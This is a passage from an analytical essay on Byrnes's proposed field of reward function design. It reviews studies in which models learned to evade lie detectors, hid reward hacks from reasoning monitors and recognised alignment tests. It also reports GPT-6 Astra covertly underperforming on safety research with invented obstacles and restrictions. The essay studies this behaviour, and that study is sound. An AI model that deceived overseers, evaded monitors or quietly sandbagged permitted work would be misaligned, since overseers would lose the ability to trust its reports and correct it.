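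This needs explaining, since no gene could specify a detector for suffering aliens. Byrnes's proposal starts with crude innate detectors in the brainstem for human faces, voices and touch, which work only on people who are physically present. A second detector learns from them which patterns of activity in the rest of the brain go with a person's presence. It trains while the senses indicate that a person is there. When nobody is there, it stops learning but keeps running, so it still responds when similar patterns occur in thought, and its response feeds into the reward.

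The freezing is essential. If the detector kept learning while a person was alone, every thought of an absent friend would be a training example labeled "nobody here", and the detector would soon stop responding to such thoughts. People would then learn to cheat their friends when they were out of sight.

Byrnes calls this "generalization upstream of the reward signals", and he uses a spider example to distinguish it from ordinary, downstream generalization. Suppose seeing a big spider gives a reward of −1. A value function might at first also give −1 to the belief that a spider is behind the sofa, because the two situations have so much in common. This is downstream generalization, and it fades if the belief itself brings no reward. If each uneventful experience moves the estimate a tenth of the way to zero, the estimate after 20 experiences is about −0.12.

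With upstream generalization, a learned predictor comes before the reward function and also responds to the belief, say at 80 percent strength. The agent now receives a real reward of −0.8 each time it has the belief, so its estimate settles at −0.8 and stays there.

The same arrangement lets people get a reward just by thinking. Someone who realises that a puzzling remark they heard an hour ago was a compliment feels pleased, although nothing around them has changed.

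### Approval and pride

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes gives compassion less weight than what he calls Approval Reward. This reward makes it feel good when another person seems pleased and bad when they seem displeased, and it is strongest when the two people are paying attention to each other. It then generalizes to imagined audiences, so a person who wears what their friends admire gets a little of the reward by picturing the friends' reaction. Byrnes identifies this feeling with pride and guesses that it happens thousands of times a day.

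He contrasts this with a designer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He argues that the robot would come to want somebody to notice it following the rules, and would be ruthless about everything else. A person can be proud of following a rule when alone because their reward function can access their thoughts.

Byrnes expects capable agents to protect their desires from change by default, but thinks Approval Reward would weaken this tendency. People often judge their desires by whether those they admire would approve, so they can welcome a change in what they want. Byrnes also thinks Approval Reward explains the common reluctance to "help" someone in a way they hate.

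Approval Reward could also interfere with the plan to cover the camera. Pride depends on what a person is doing or thinking now, whereas most pessimistic arguments assume an agent that cares about distant results and treats everything before them as a means. In Byrnes's example, someone saving for a car is already pleased with their own good sense three months before the car arrives. Similarly, an agent that felt imagined disapproval at the mere idea of deceiving its supervisors would get negative reward from the idea before it gained anything from the deception.

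Much of this depends on whose approval the agent imagines. Byrnes says Approval Reward also drives people to seek status and avoid blame, and makes them feel proud when they mock a stranger for wearing the wrong jeans. He also expects an AI with this reward to change considerably when it reflects on its desires, perhaps more than people do, since it would have more ways to modify itself. A designer who copied the mechanism would get an agent that is easier to correct, but would be somewhat less sure what values it would end up with.

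### How far the human example goes

The neuroscience mixes established findings with conjecture. Newborn babies turn to follow face-like patterns more than scrambled ones, which fits an innate detector for people. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues found cells in the hypothalamus of mice that are active during parenting. When the researchers switched these cells on in males that had never mated, the males groomed pups. So the brain has innate social circuits, some of them in the region where Byrnes places the source of compassion. But he describes his own cell groups as hypothesised, and neither finding shows whether a detector learns when other people are present and stops learning when the person is alone. He says that nobody has worked out all the details of Approval Reward in people, or knows how to build it into an AI.

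One objection is that some people lack compassion, and Byrnes allows that some sociopaths may lack Approval Reward. This partly supports his view, because if kindness came from intelligence or general learning ability alone, we wouldn't expect to find clever people without it. Their existence suggests that kindness depends on some particular machinery. But it is also a bad sign for anyone trying to build that machinery into an AI. On the strictest clinical measures, psychopathy affects around one adult in a hundred, and these people have nearly the same genes as everyone else. A rough copy of the brain's rewards in a computer would differ from the original far more than one person's brain differs from another's. A company might also run a million copies of one system, all with the same fault.

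Critics add that evolution could test innate rewards over the whole lives of countless generations of animals. Engineers cannot repeat that search, but they may not have to, because they can study the result. It may be harder to reproduce the conditions humans grow up in. As he notes, an AI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, in a human society, and the innate rewards may work only in someone who does.

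The most serious weakness of the human example is that it covers only agents with human abilities. Humans have always lived among people about as capable as themselves, who could notice and punish bad behaviour, and nobody has been able to copy themselves or rewrite their own drives. The few who came closest to escaping other people's control, such as absolute rulers, often behaved badly. Human social instincts are good evidence that a reward function can help produce real concern for others, but much weaker evidence that this concern would survive in an agent that could outwit everyone.

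### Rewards that look inside a model

If a good reward has to respond to thoughts, it needs a way to read them, which researchers can now do to some extent with language models. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate, for example, whether a statement is a lie. But a model trained against a probe may learn to evade it instead of becoming honest.

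*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this worry on about 65,000 examples, each with a true and a deceptive answer. In one, a finance chief asks the company's AI system whether anything unusual has happened, and the system has a log showing that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children. Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on 5 percent of the data and used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie scored 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These scores imitate hurried human judges, who prefer a pleasant lie unless something alerts them.

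The results depended on the training method. Some models explored during training by writing their own answers and learning from the scores. When the detector caught less than about 70 percent of lies, these models gave deceptive answers more than 85 percent of the time. When it caught 95 percent, only 8 percent of their answers in one test were lies. Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers instead gave deceptive answers less than 25 percent of the time at realistic detection rates. A strong penalty for departing from the starting model also kept the exploring models honest.

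The scores allow a rough check on what the exploring models learned. If a model couldn't tell which lies the detector would catch, and the detector caught a share p of them, lying would earn 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p on average. This is more than the 1 point for honesty only when p is below one third. The models turned to lying when p was about twice that, which suggests that they had learned to tell which lies would succeed.

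Even with the best detectors, an undetected lie still earned the most reward. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the models trained with those detectors stayed honest because so few lies got through that the reward model never learned to favour them. A more powerful reward model generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to have more accurate detectors, but also to need fewer examples to find a gap in them. Byrnes's claim that the best strategy under such rewards is to lie undetected holds here, as does his concession that training may never find that strategy.

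*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, used a more realistic coding environment. Some models again learned to conceal deception from the detector. Combining a detector penalty with a sufficiently strong penalty for departing from the original model could prevent this.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had more encouraging results on factual errors. They used a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model. A stronger model with web search labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false. The researchers then trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's internal activity. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and their scores were the main part of the reward.

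The complete system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. Most of this reduction came from the correction process, in which the probes kept flagging claims and the system picked the best of 32 attempted repairs. Without that process, the trained model made 10 percent fewer false claims. Its answers contained about 63 checkable claims each, as many as before, so it hadn't just become more cautious. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the stronger model with web search.

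Prasad and colleagues guarded against evasion by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model while that copy read the trained model's text. They conclude that learning to correct errors was easier for the model than learning to fool the probes, but accept that more training might change this.

Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the activity of the frozen original model, not that of the model in training. The verdict in both experiments therefore depended only on the text, so these rewards are still behaviorist by Byrnes's definition, though the detectors had unusually good information for judging the text. Neither experiment tested the setup in Byrnes's account of the brain, where the detector stops learning but continues to read the live thoughts of the agent it rewards.

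*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) is closer to it in spirit. The paper points out that different internal processes can produce the same text and so receive the same reward, which is a version of Byrnes's complaint. To address this, it uses a small reward model of about 46 million parameters to score patterns in a language model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next. The aim is to improve reasoning, and it is an open question whether a similar signal could favour honest motives over dishonest ones.

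Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the reasoning the model wrote before its answers. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording related to hacking fell by 61 percent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

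In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions in the other run. This was one small run, and written reasoning is easier to change than a model's internal activity. Still, it is a clear example of a reward that was based on something like thoughts and mostly changed how openly the model expressed them.

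The result adds to the reasons for keeping monitoring separate from training. In a report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Reward designers who wanted to use internal signals would be competing for them with the people who use them to catch misbehaviour. One compromise is to use some detectors for reward and keep others for monitoring, and Cundy and Gleave recommend extra monitoring of this kind.

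### Goals that leave room for error

Other researchers accept that the reward or goal will be somewhat wrong and try to limit the damage. One idea is to make the agent risk-averse. Suppose its utility from x units of resources is 1 − exp(−x/10), which rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. A guaranteed payment of 10 units is worth about 0.63. Seizing all resources is worth nearly 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the agent prefers the payment unless its chance of success is above about 63 percent. This assumes that training can instil such a utility function, that people can credibly promise the payment, and that the attempt remains risky, which becomes less likely as the agent becomes more capable.

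A second idea is a goal that permits shutdown. Byrnes sketches an agent that scores each plan on how many paperclips it will produce and on whether people remain in control throughout. If the agent scored control only at the end of the plan, it could seize power now and hand it back later. The sketch assumes that the agent's concept of "people remain in control" stays sound when the agent considers plans nobody has thought of before.

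A reader of *Reward Function Design* recommended a more formal version, *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, which transforms a goal so that the agent stays useful and still allows people to shut it down. According to the reader, this requires an agent that maximises its reward and follows causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. The first requirement is awkward because many other hopes for alignment, including Turner's, depend on agents that do not maximise reward. The evidence for this method so far comes mainly from toy models.

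Another reader suggested that an agent could treat reward as evidence about what is valuable, much as Alice's robot does in inverse reward design. It would then hesitate before doing anything irreversible. Suppose a plan would gain 10 if the agent has understood its rewards correctly and lose 10,000 if it hasn't. If the chance of a misunderstanding is 1 percent, the plan's expected value is about −90 and the agent rejects it. If the chance is 0.01 percent, the expected value is about +9 and the agent goes ahead. As with assistance games, the protection lasts only while the agent remains uncertain enough about the right things.

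## Does the question matter if advanced AI is built from language models?

Byrnes excludes language models from his most pessimistic claims about reward. He thinks they get most of their abilities and character from imitating human text, so their reward functions matter much less than a pure RL agent's would. If he is right and advanced AI is built from language models, researchers in his proposed field would be preparing for a kind of AI that nobody builds. If RL already shapes language models deeply, research on rewards is urgent, but for language models rather than the systems he has in mind.

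### The case for imitation

Byrnes set out his reasons in July 2026. He accepts that RL from verifiable rewards makes language models far more useful, but he says imitation is a much bigger factor.

His first reason is that RL gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. In pretraining, a model predicts every token of a text (a word or part of a word) and gets a correction for each one. In RL, it may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether its answer passed. A pass-or-fail result conveys at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits if the model passes once in a hundred attempts. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens and pretraining conveys about one bit per token, RL conveys at most a ten-thousandth as much information from the same amount of text. Byrnes estimates that even if RL used half of a model's training compute, it might supply only 0.01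 percent of the information.

He makes the same point with probabilities. Suppose an untrained network has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of completing some task. Imitation might raise this to 1 in 1,000, and RL might then raise it to 90 percent. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, imitation contributes about 322 bits and RL about 10, although those 10 turn a useless system into a useful one.

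His second reason is that models still reason in fairly readable English. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so RL does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, and Byrnes expects that a lot of RL would turn it into something like random tokens.

Byrnes's third reason concerns the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He expects RL's share of the changes to be about as small as its share of the information. One reader replied that this doesn't follow, because RL can adjust the model on every token of a successful attempt, much as pretraining would. But several studies comparing models before and after RL found small changes, often confined to a small part of the network.

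Byrnes also cites experiments on what RL adds to a model's abilities. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original model could generally solve the problems its RL-trained version could, if it had up to about 1,000 attempts. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning moves it already knows, such as backtracking. Byrnes warns that these studies used open models that are now out of date.

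### Can RL teach something new?

NVIDIA's ProRL study (2025) found evidence to the contrary. It gave a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, unusually long RL training. The original model never solved some tasks, however many attempts it made, but the trained model solved them every time. The study concluded that RL can discover problem-solving methods that are entirely absent from the original model.

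Byrnes doubts that they showed this. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the original model gets each step right 10 percent of the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 1 in 10²⁰, so nobody would ever see it succeed. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95 percent, the model solves the whole problem about 36 percent of the time, even though the original model could already do each step some of the time.

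This explanation is plausible, but it gives little reassurance about safety. A plan to deceive an overseer would also consist of familiar steps. A model that went from never completing such a plan to completing it a third of the time would, in practice, have a new ability.

### RL's share of the computing

Another reader asked why AI companies would spend 20 percent or more of their training compute on RL if it contributed so little. That figure is a guess. Byrnes first put it at more than 50 percent, based on a vague memory of a source he calls unreliable. He changed it to 20 percent after someone reported an estimate that an AI system had made from public models and hints about private ones. Scale AI has said that more than half of its training work involves RL, but that describes one supplier's projects, not the share of compute spent on RL.

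Even an exact figure wouldn't settle the dispute, because a sensible company divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on each method brings the same benefit. Pretraining has steeply diminishing returns. By one reader's estimate, ten times as much compute removes only about 11 percent of the remaining avoidable error. A company could therefore have good reason to spend a fifth of its budget on RL even if pretraining had supplied nearly everything the model knows.

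Byrnes answers that RL makes a small change in exactly the places that companies care about. Training a model to imitate another model that has already had RL is a cheaper way to make the same change. Companies do this when they can, but the most advanced model has no better model to copy. This practice blurs the line between imitation and RL. Byrnes counts the copied reasoning as a product of RL, although the model that copied it learned it by imitation.

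### How much information does a goal need?

One reader objected that the amount of information is the wrong measure for alignment. A model learns an enormous number of facts in pretraining, but hardly any of them affect whether it is safe. Its goals and dispositions might take very little information to specify and still matter more than all the rest. In Byrnes's own Reversi example, flipping the sign of the reward changes only one bit but produces a program that tries to lose. The reader thought RL might produce either a ruthless agent with a few leftover human habits or an enthusiastic human-like one with some ruthless instincts, and that we can't determine which from RL's share of the information.

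Byrnes called this a very reasonable position, but added that pretraining supplies goals as well as facts. A model that continues "I'm cold" with a sentence about putting on a coat has learned something like a goal, and once it has tools it can act on that goal. He expects RL to weaken the decency that models learn from human text, at a rate nobody knows. He contrasts Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which was trained without RL and was badly misaligned in a recognisably human way, with more recent models, in which he sees ruthless goal-seeking. If the small amount of RL used so far has caused this, he says, it is a bad sign for models that will have much more.

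By Byrnes's own account, reward functions matter for language models and will matter more as RL grows. Some evidence supports this trend. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they were being rewarded, graded or overseen as capabilities-focused RL continued. The increase appeared in games as well as in tests of alignment and capability, which fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that a model's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed graders wanted.

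The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* takes the worry further. A persona is the character a language model plays, such as Claude. Developers can now make one reliably helpful with fairly few examples because human text is full of helpful people, but that text contains no superintelligent beings. If RL made a model superintelligent, the model would have to work out what its character would want in situations no human has faced. The essay argues that a long course of programming and mathematics problems is so unlike the way people develop their values that we shouldn't expect the same result.

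One reader replied that training would strengthen the character's motives throughout, and they would mostly persist. The model would never suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. Another reader pointed out that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no good examples to follow either. These replies make the outcome less certain, but they don't explain what would keep a character's motives stable if the rewards favoured different ones.

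### How long will the reasoning stay readable?

Another objection to the argument from readable reasoning is that a model's text can be readable and still leave out or misdescribe the computation behind it. Mathematicians, for example, often say that a new idea came to them without words, and then they write it up in ordinary notation. Byrnes replied that his point was about how much a model can change. A teenager taking her first number theory course would find the notes she writes years later as a research mathematician almost impossible to follow, even the parts in words. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours. Byrnes doesn't think RL has changed any language model that much.

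Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind reasons in the opposite direction. He starts from the claim that models get most of their abilities from imitation and infers that their reasoning will stay readable for some time. Either inference may be sound, but using both would be circular, so the claim about imitation needs independent support.

New designs may weaken the evidence anyway. An ordinary language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it has to write down its intermediate steps to think for long. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model run information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Safety researchers worried that this would make models harder to control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring written reasoning. He expects monitoring to get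 harder, but for reasons unrelated to such design changes.

A reader of Byrnes's argument thinks the growth of RL will encourage designs of this kind. Today's standard design became popular largely because it can be pretrained efficiently on huge amounts of text, and this advantage matters less as RL takes up a larger share of training. Byrnes accepts that an important change in how companies train models could end the readable reasoning.

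### The December 2025 claims a year later

When Byrnes proposed the field in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he argued that language models had not reached AGI because they couldn't found and run companies, as people can, and because people learn to drive with little instruction. A year later, language models finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also settled famous open problems in mathematics, disproving Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture.

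Language models have also become better at office work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can update customer records, do research online, analyse scientific data, and build and test a website. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models use a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Byrnes's contrast is now much less sharp, though doing the jobs a company needs done is not the same as founding and running the company.

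He now says that language models will never be able to do a certain kind of "figuring things out" that people can do, especially over long periods. He finds it hard to turn this claim into predictions about particular tasks, which makes it hard to test. He is confident that language models won't invent technology centuries ahead of ours. He only leans towards thinking they couldn't wipe out humanity, and he wants far more people to work on that risk.

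The successes so far are not decisive evidence for either imitation or RL. Byrnes expects language models to do best where they have both human ideas to imitate and answers that a computer can check, as in programming and mathematics. Mathematicians could quickly understand a language model's solution to the unit distance problem using ideas they already had, which Byrnes takes as a sign that the model had recombined human knowledge rather than built a new body of its own. Even if he is right, language models have achieved a lot by recombining human knowledge, which weakens the case for expecting researchers to return to pure RL agents.

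### How developers reward language models now

For programming tasks, developers base rewards mainly on automatic checks. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers on the subject. When code can run, developers usually reward a model if the code compiles and passes its tests. When it can't run, for example because the model is completing a fragment, they may compare the code with a reference answer or use a trained model to judge it.

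All of these signals leave something out. A program can pass every test and still have a security flaw, and a summary of a program can resemble the reference text without being correct. One method in the review, Posterior-GRPO, rewards good reasoning only if the code also works, so that persuasive reasoning can't make up for a wrong answer. Masud and colleagues recommend this general approach of using tests to check correctness and learned judgements to score secondary qualities. The approach requires a test for what matters most, and nobody has a test for whether an agent cares about people.

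For work without a single correct answer, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a second model uses to score answers. Suppose an answer to a medical question earns 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 for explaining why, and loses 4 for giving a wrong dose. An answer that recommends the ambulance without explaining why and gets the dose wrong scores 1. Applying the rubric requires knowledge of medicine and English, but the reward is still only a number.

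General principles can replace a rubric. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, then trains on the improved versions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, in place of the human judges in RL from human feedback. People write the principles, but they don't have to label individual answers as harmful. The constitution Anthropic now uses for Claude is much longer than the original list.

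Using a language model as the judge removes part of Byrnes's worry that a reward function must be code. The code can now be a few lines that send an answer and a document in English to a model and return its score, so nobody has to define a concept like honesty in code. Byrnes allows for such judges but counts them among the proposals that fail, because he expects a capable agent to learn how to fool them. Better language models make better judges but also more resourceful agents, so progress in AI doesn't clearly favour either.

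One reader of his proposal thought the field was needed for language models too. In this reader's view, pretraining gives a model many potential ways of behaving and RL selects among them, so alignment depends mainly on RL. Yet researchers mostly study the results of the few reward schemes that companies already use. They seldom try different reward functions, and there is little theory about how the alternatives would affect more capable models.

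### The claim that specification is solved

A more optimistic view is that language models have largely solved the problem of telling a machine what we want. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that programming languages have no term for happiness. A programmer who wanted an AI to promote it would have to define it in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses, which nobody could do in 2014. A language model instead learns what "happiness" means from how people use the word, and can apply it to new cases.

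Language models can often work out unstated intentions too. In one test question, a child asked where to find the farm their dog went to, and a model correctly inferred that it should tell the child to ask their parents. Training on human examples and comparisons helped with this. People preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which was trained this way, to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger.

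Even on this view, alignment as a whole is still unsolved. Users can trick models into abandoning their values. Those values might also wear away in a system with a long memory, and somebody still has to choose them. Proponents argue that researchers can now study these problems on systems that have at least some human values, which was impossible before.

Byrnes replies that an agent can understand what its designers wanted without wanting it too. He borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens tell us that they created us and meant us to eat our children, but made a mistake. They offer to correct our genes. We would understand what they intended and still fight them.

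The example is persuasive for an agent that forms its motives before it learns what its designers meant. Language models learn a great deal about people before RL shapes their motives, so RL can strengthen an existing tendency to do what people mean. The problem of stating a goal has therefore become much smaller for language models, but it is less clear that training on a well-stated goal gives a model that goal.

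### Covert underperformance at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was doing worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the findings. Staff had seen Astra add unnecessary preliminary steps, abandon solutions that worked, and report obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In one case, a project to evaluate sabotage by models was stuck for days until the researcher switched models.

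OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the two tasks in each pair had the same technical content. They differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden rubric when the task looked like safety research and about 16 percent when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

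Open refusals explain little of this gap, which fell from 6 percentage points to 5 when OpenAI removed them. It was still 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed the attempts in which Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 only after OpenAI removed every attempt in which the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt.

The simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. Some of the research involved training models to evade monitors, which can look harmful out of context, and adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or trying to hold back safety research as part of a strategy. But Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

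The gap was close to zero at the start of RL and grew to 6 points during training. IT之家 also reports that, in certain tests, one of the RL graders gave higher scores for quiet underperformance than for an open refusal or a finished task. That grader is a faulty reward function, and people who study rewards might learn to catch this kind of fault before training. However, OpenAI could not establish that the grader caused the behaviour.

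Training the model to imitate one set of examples made it more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. When the researchers subtracted that set's effect from the final model's weights, the gap disappeared, but further experiments did not show that the examples alone explained it, and the cause is still unknown. OpenAI had complete access to the training of a model that understands English instructions very well, yet the model still developed a disposition that OpenAI hadn't intended and couldn't trace. Researchers who studied only reward functions could easily miss a cause that lay partly in the examples.

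### Companies that start from RL

Some companies want to do without imitation. One is David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, whose founding Kahn reported in January 2026 in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver predicts that attempts to build superintelligence from language models will fail, because these models learn from human intelligence and don't build their own. He compares human data to a fossil fuel and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable one.

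One of Byrnes's readers, discussing the same comparison, thought human writing was more like a crop, since people keep producing more of it. But the amount written each year is small compared with what people have already written, and language models now write part of the new text.

In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Ineffable's investors Huang and Lin write enthusiastically about a "superlearner" that will discover everything through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining and no imitation. It will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". Such an agent would not begin with human ideas of honesty or kindness that training could strengthen. Its goals would depend on that world and on its rewards, so Silver and Sutton's proposal to let users steer the reward would have to work far better than it would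 have to for a language model.

Byrnes puts Sutton's Oak Lab and LeCun's AMI Labs in the same category. He also includes companies and institutes that take their ideas from the brain, among them Numenta and his own employer, Astera. These groups don't share a single design. LeCun's plan, for instance, uses built-in costs instead of rewards.

There are good reasons to doubt that this approach will reach AGI first. Before language models, RL did poorly in complicated settings, because an agent that knows nothing rarely does anything worth rewarding. AlphaZero learned from quick games with exact rules and a clear winner, which a task like founding a company doesn't offer. Silver is betting that his company can build a training environment that makes up for this.

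The value of Byrnes's field depends partly on how likely the first AGI is to be an RL agent of this kind. If the chance is one in ten, and the field's work would be useless otherwise, its expected importance is a tenth of what it would be if such an agent were certain. Byrnes's problem is roughly ten times as neglected as the study of what a model believes when its output is false, so this discount would cancel that advantage. The problem is about fifty times as neglected as reverse engineering as a whole, so a fivefold advantage would remain over that field. The discount should be smaller if the same research also helps people choose rewards for language models.

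## Would a separate field do better than the existing ones?

A problem can deserve more researchers even if it doesn't need its own field. A research field lets strangers build on one another's work. Its members agree on some problems and on how to tell whether anyone has solved them. They have places to publish, textbooks for newcomers, supervisors who take students, and funders who recognise the subject. Setting all this up takes years of effort from people who could have worked on the problem itself, so it is worth doing only if the lack of a field is holding the work back.

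### What reward design already has

In August 2024 the first Reinforcement Learning Conference hosted a workshop called Reinforcement Learning Beyond Rewards. In his workshop paper, *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) of Google DeepMind complained that most RL researchers presume a meaningful reward and study only how to maximise it. Byrnes makes a similar complaint about textbooks, but Mathewson's reason is different. He argues that writing a reward by hand for every new task takes too much human effort, so agents that depend on hand-written rewards will never manage in the real world. He describes how Sony trained an agent to race in the video game Gran Turismo. When the agent was rewarded only for progress, it could follow a fast opponent and collect reward without risking a collision, so the team added a reward for overtaking.

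The subject also has university lectures, and surveys on shaping and on rewards for programming. Shared robot tasks serve as benchmarks for systems that write reward functions. The subject's potential audience is large. Knox reports that 92 percent of 24 expert RL practitioners surveyed had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

Byrnes's narrower question has much less. The nearest thing to a textbook is his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of 15 blog posts from 2022. He turned it into a 200-page PDF because several people wanted to cite it but couldn't or wouldn't cite blog posts. The revised edition makes reward function design a priority for research, according to a summary posted with *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. The question has no regular workshop, and Astera has been its main funder since August 2022. Money and a workshop could fix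 most of this, but not the lack of a benchmark, because nobody knows how to measure whether an agent cares about people.

### The precedent of interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of neural networks, is an example of a small group becoming a field. Around 2020 it consisted of Chris Olah and a few collaborators. In his introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Neel Nanda, Robert Wiblin says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. It now has workshops at the big machine-learning conferences, and mentoring programmes such as MATS bring in newcomers.

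In one MATS project, two newcomers, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, had an original model write the text and used its RL-trained version mainly to determine when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the trained model's advantage. A field benefits when it can give newcomers a good question and get an answer like this.

Much of the field's effort went into the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a model's internal activity from a small number of active features. Researchers scored autoencoders on how accurately they rebuilt the activity with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score meant for understanding a model.

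In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the tool on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with tricks that were not in the detector's training data. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to handle new tricks better, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. They compared it with a simple linear probe on the model's raw activity.

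The probe was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector that used a single feature could not fit the training examples, while one that used about 20 fitted them but did clearly worse on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder did help the team notice accidental patterns in their data, such as formatting differences between harmful and harmless requests. Smith and colleagues deprioritized this research and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, another group also reported no consistent advantage over simpler methods, and warned that how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activity may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

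By the end of the year the team had overhauled its approach. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models where success would make them more confident about a larger goal. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working. Its members say they learned little in the first six months about whether sparse autoencoders were promising, because they were measuring the wrong thing. Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead.

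Their favourite example, which Nanda (2025) also uses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0 percent of the company's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of internal activity that went with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing, did no better.

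A field's size is therefore poor evidence that its work is succeeding, because a field can grow very fast while its members improve a score they chose themselves. In interpretability, the useful correction came from comparing the favoured tool with a method that took fewer resources, on a task that outsiders cared about. Reward designers who wanted to produce caring agents would find such a test harder to run than interpretability researchers, who had real models to work on, because the agents Byrnes has in mind do not exist. Google DeepMind advises that when the best available proxy tasks are extremely limited, it is usually better to wait until models improve.

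Some people reject this advice. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin restricted to plans that would work within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if researchers judge everything by task scores, only work that beats simple methods survives, whether or not it produced any understanding. Byrnes doesn't want to wait because he expects events to move too fast once somebody knows how to build the agents.

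The comparison with Newton and Darwin supports the other side more than the commenter intended. Neither needed to know what his theory would be good for, but both had plenty of evidence that could have proved them wrong. Newton had decades of careful planetary observations, and Darwin had thousands of specimens. A field of reward design can also do without a plan for its eventual use if it has such evidence.

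### One choice among several

A training run depends on data, the environment, network design and human oversight as well as the reward. When Anthropic's researchers added one line to a model's instructions, they greatly reduced its misbehaviour without changing the reward. A field that studied rewards in isolation might miss the cause of most failures.

There is a mathematical version of this objection. In the standard theory, the reward at each step depends only on the current state and what happens next. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no reward function of this form. A small example shows why. Suppose a robot passes through two corridors in turn, and its owner wants it to keep to the same side in both. Either side will do. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left or right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. Keeping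 left throughout must beat changing sides, so

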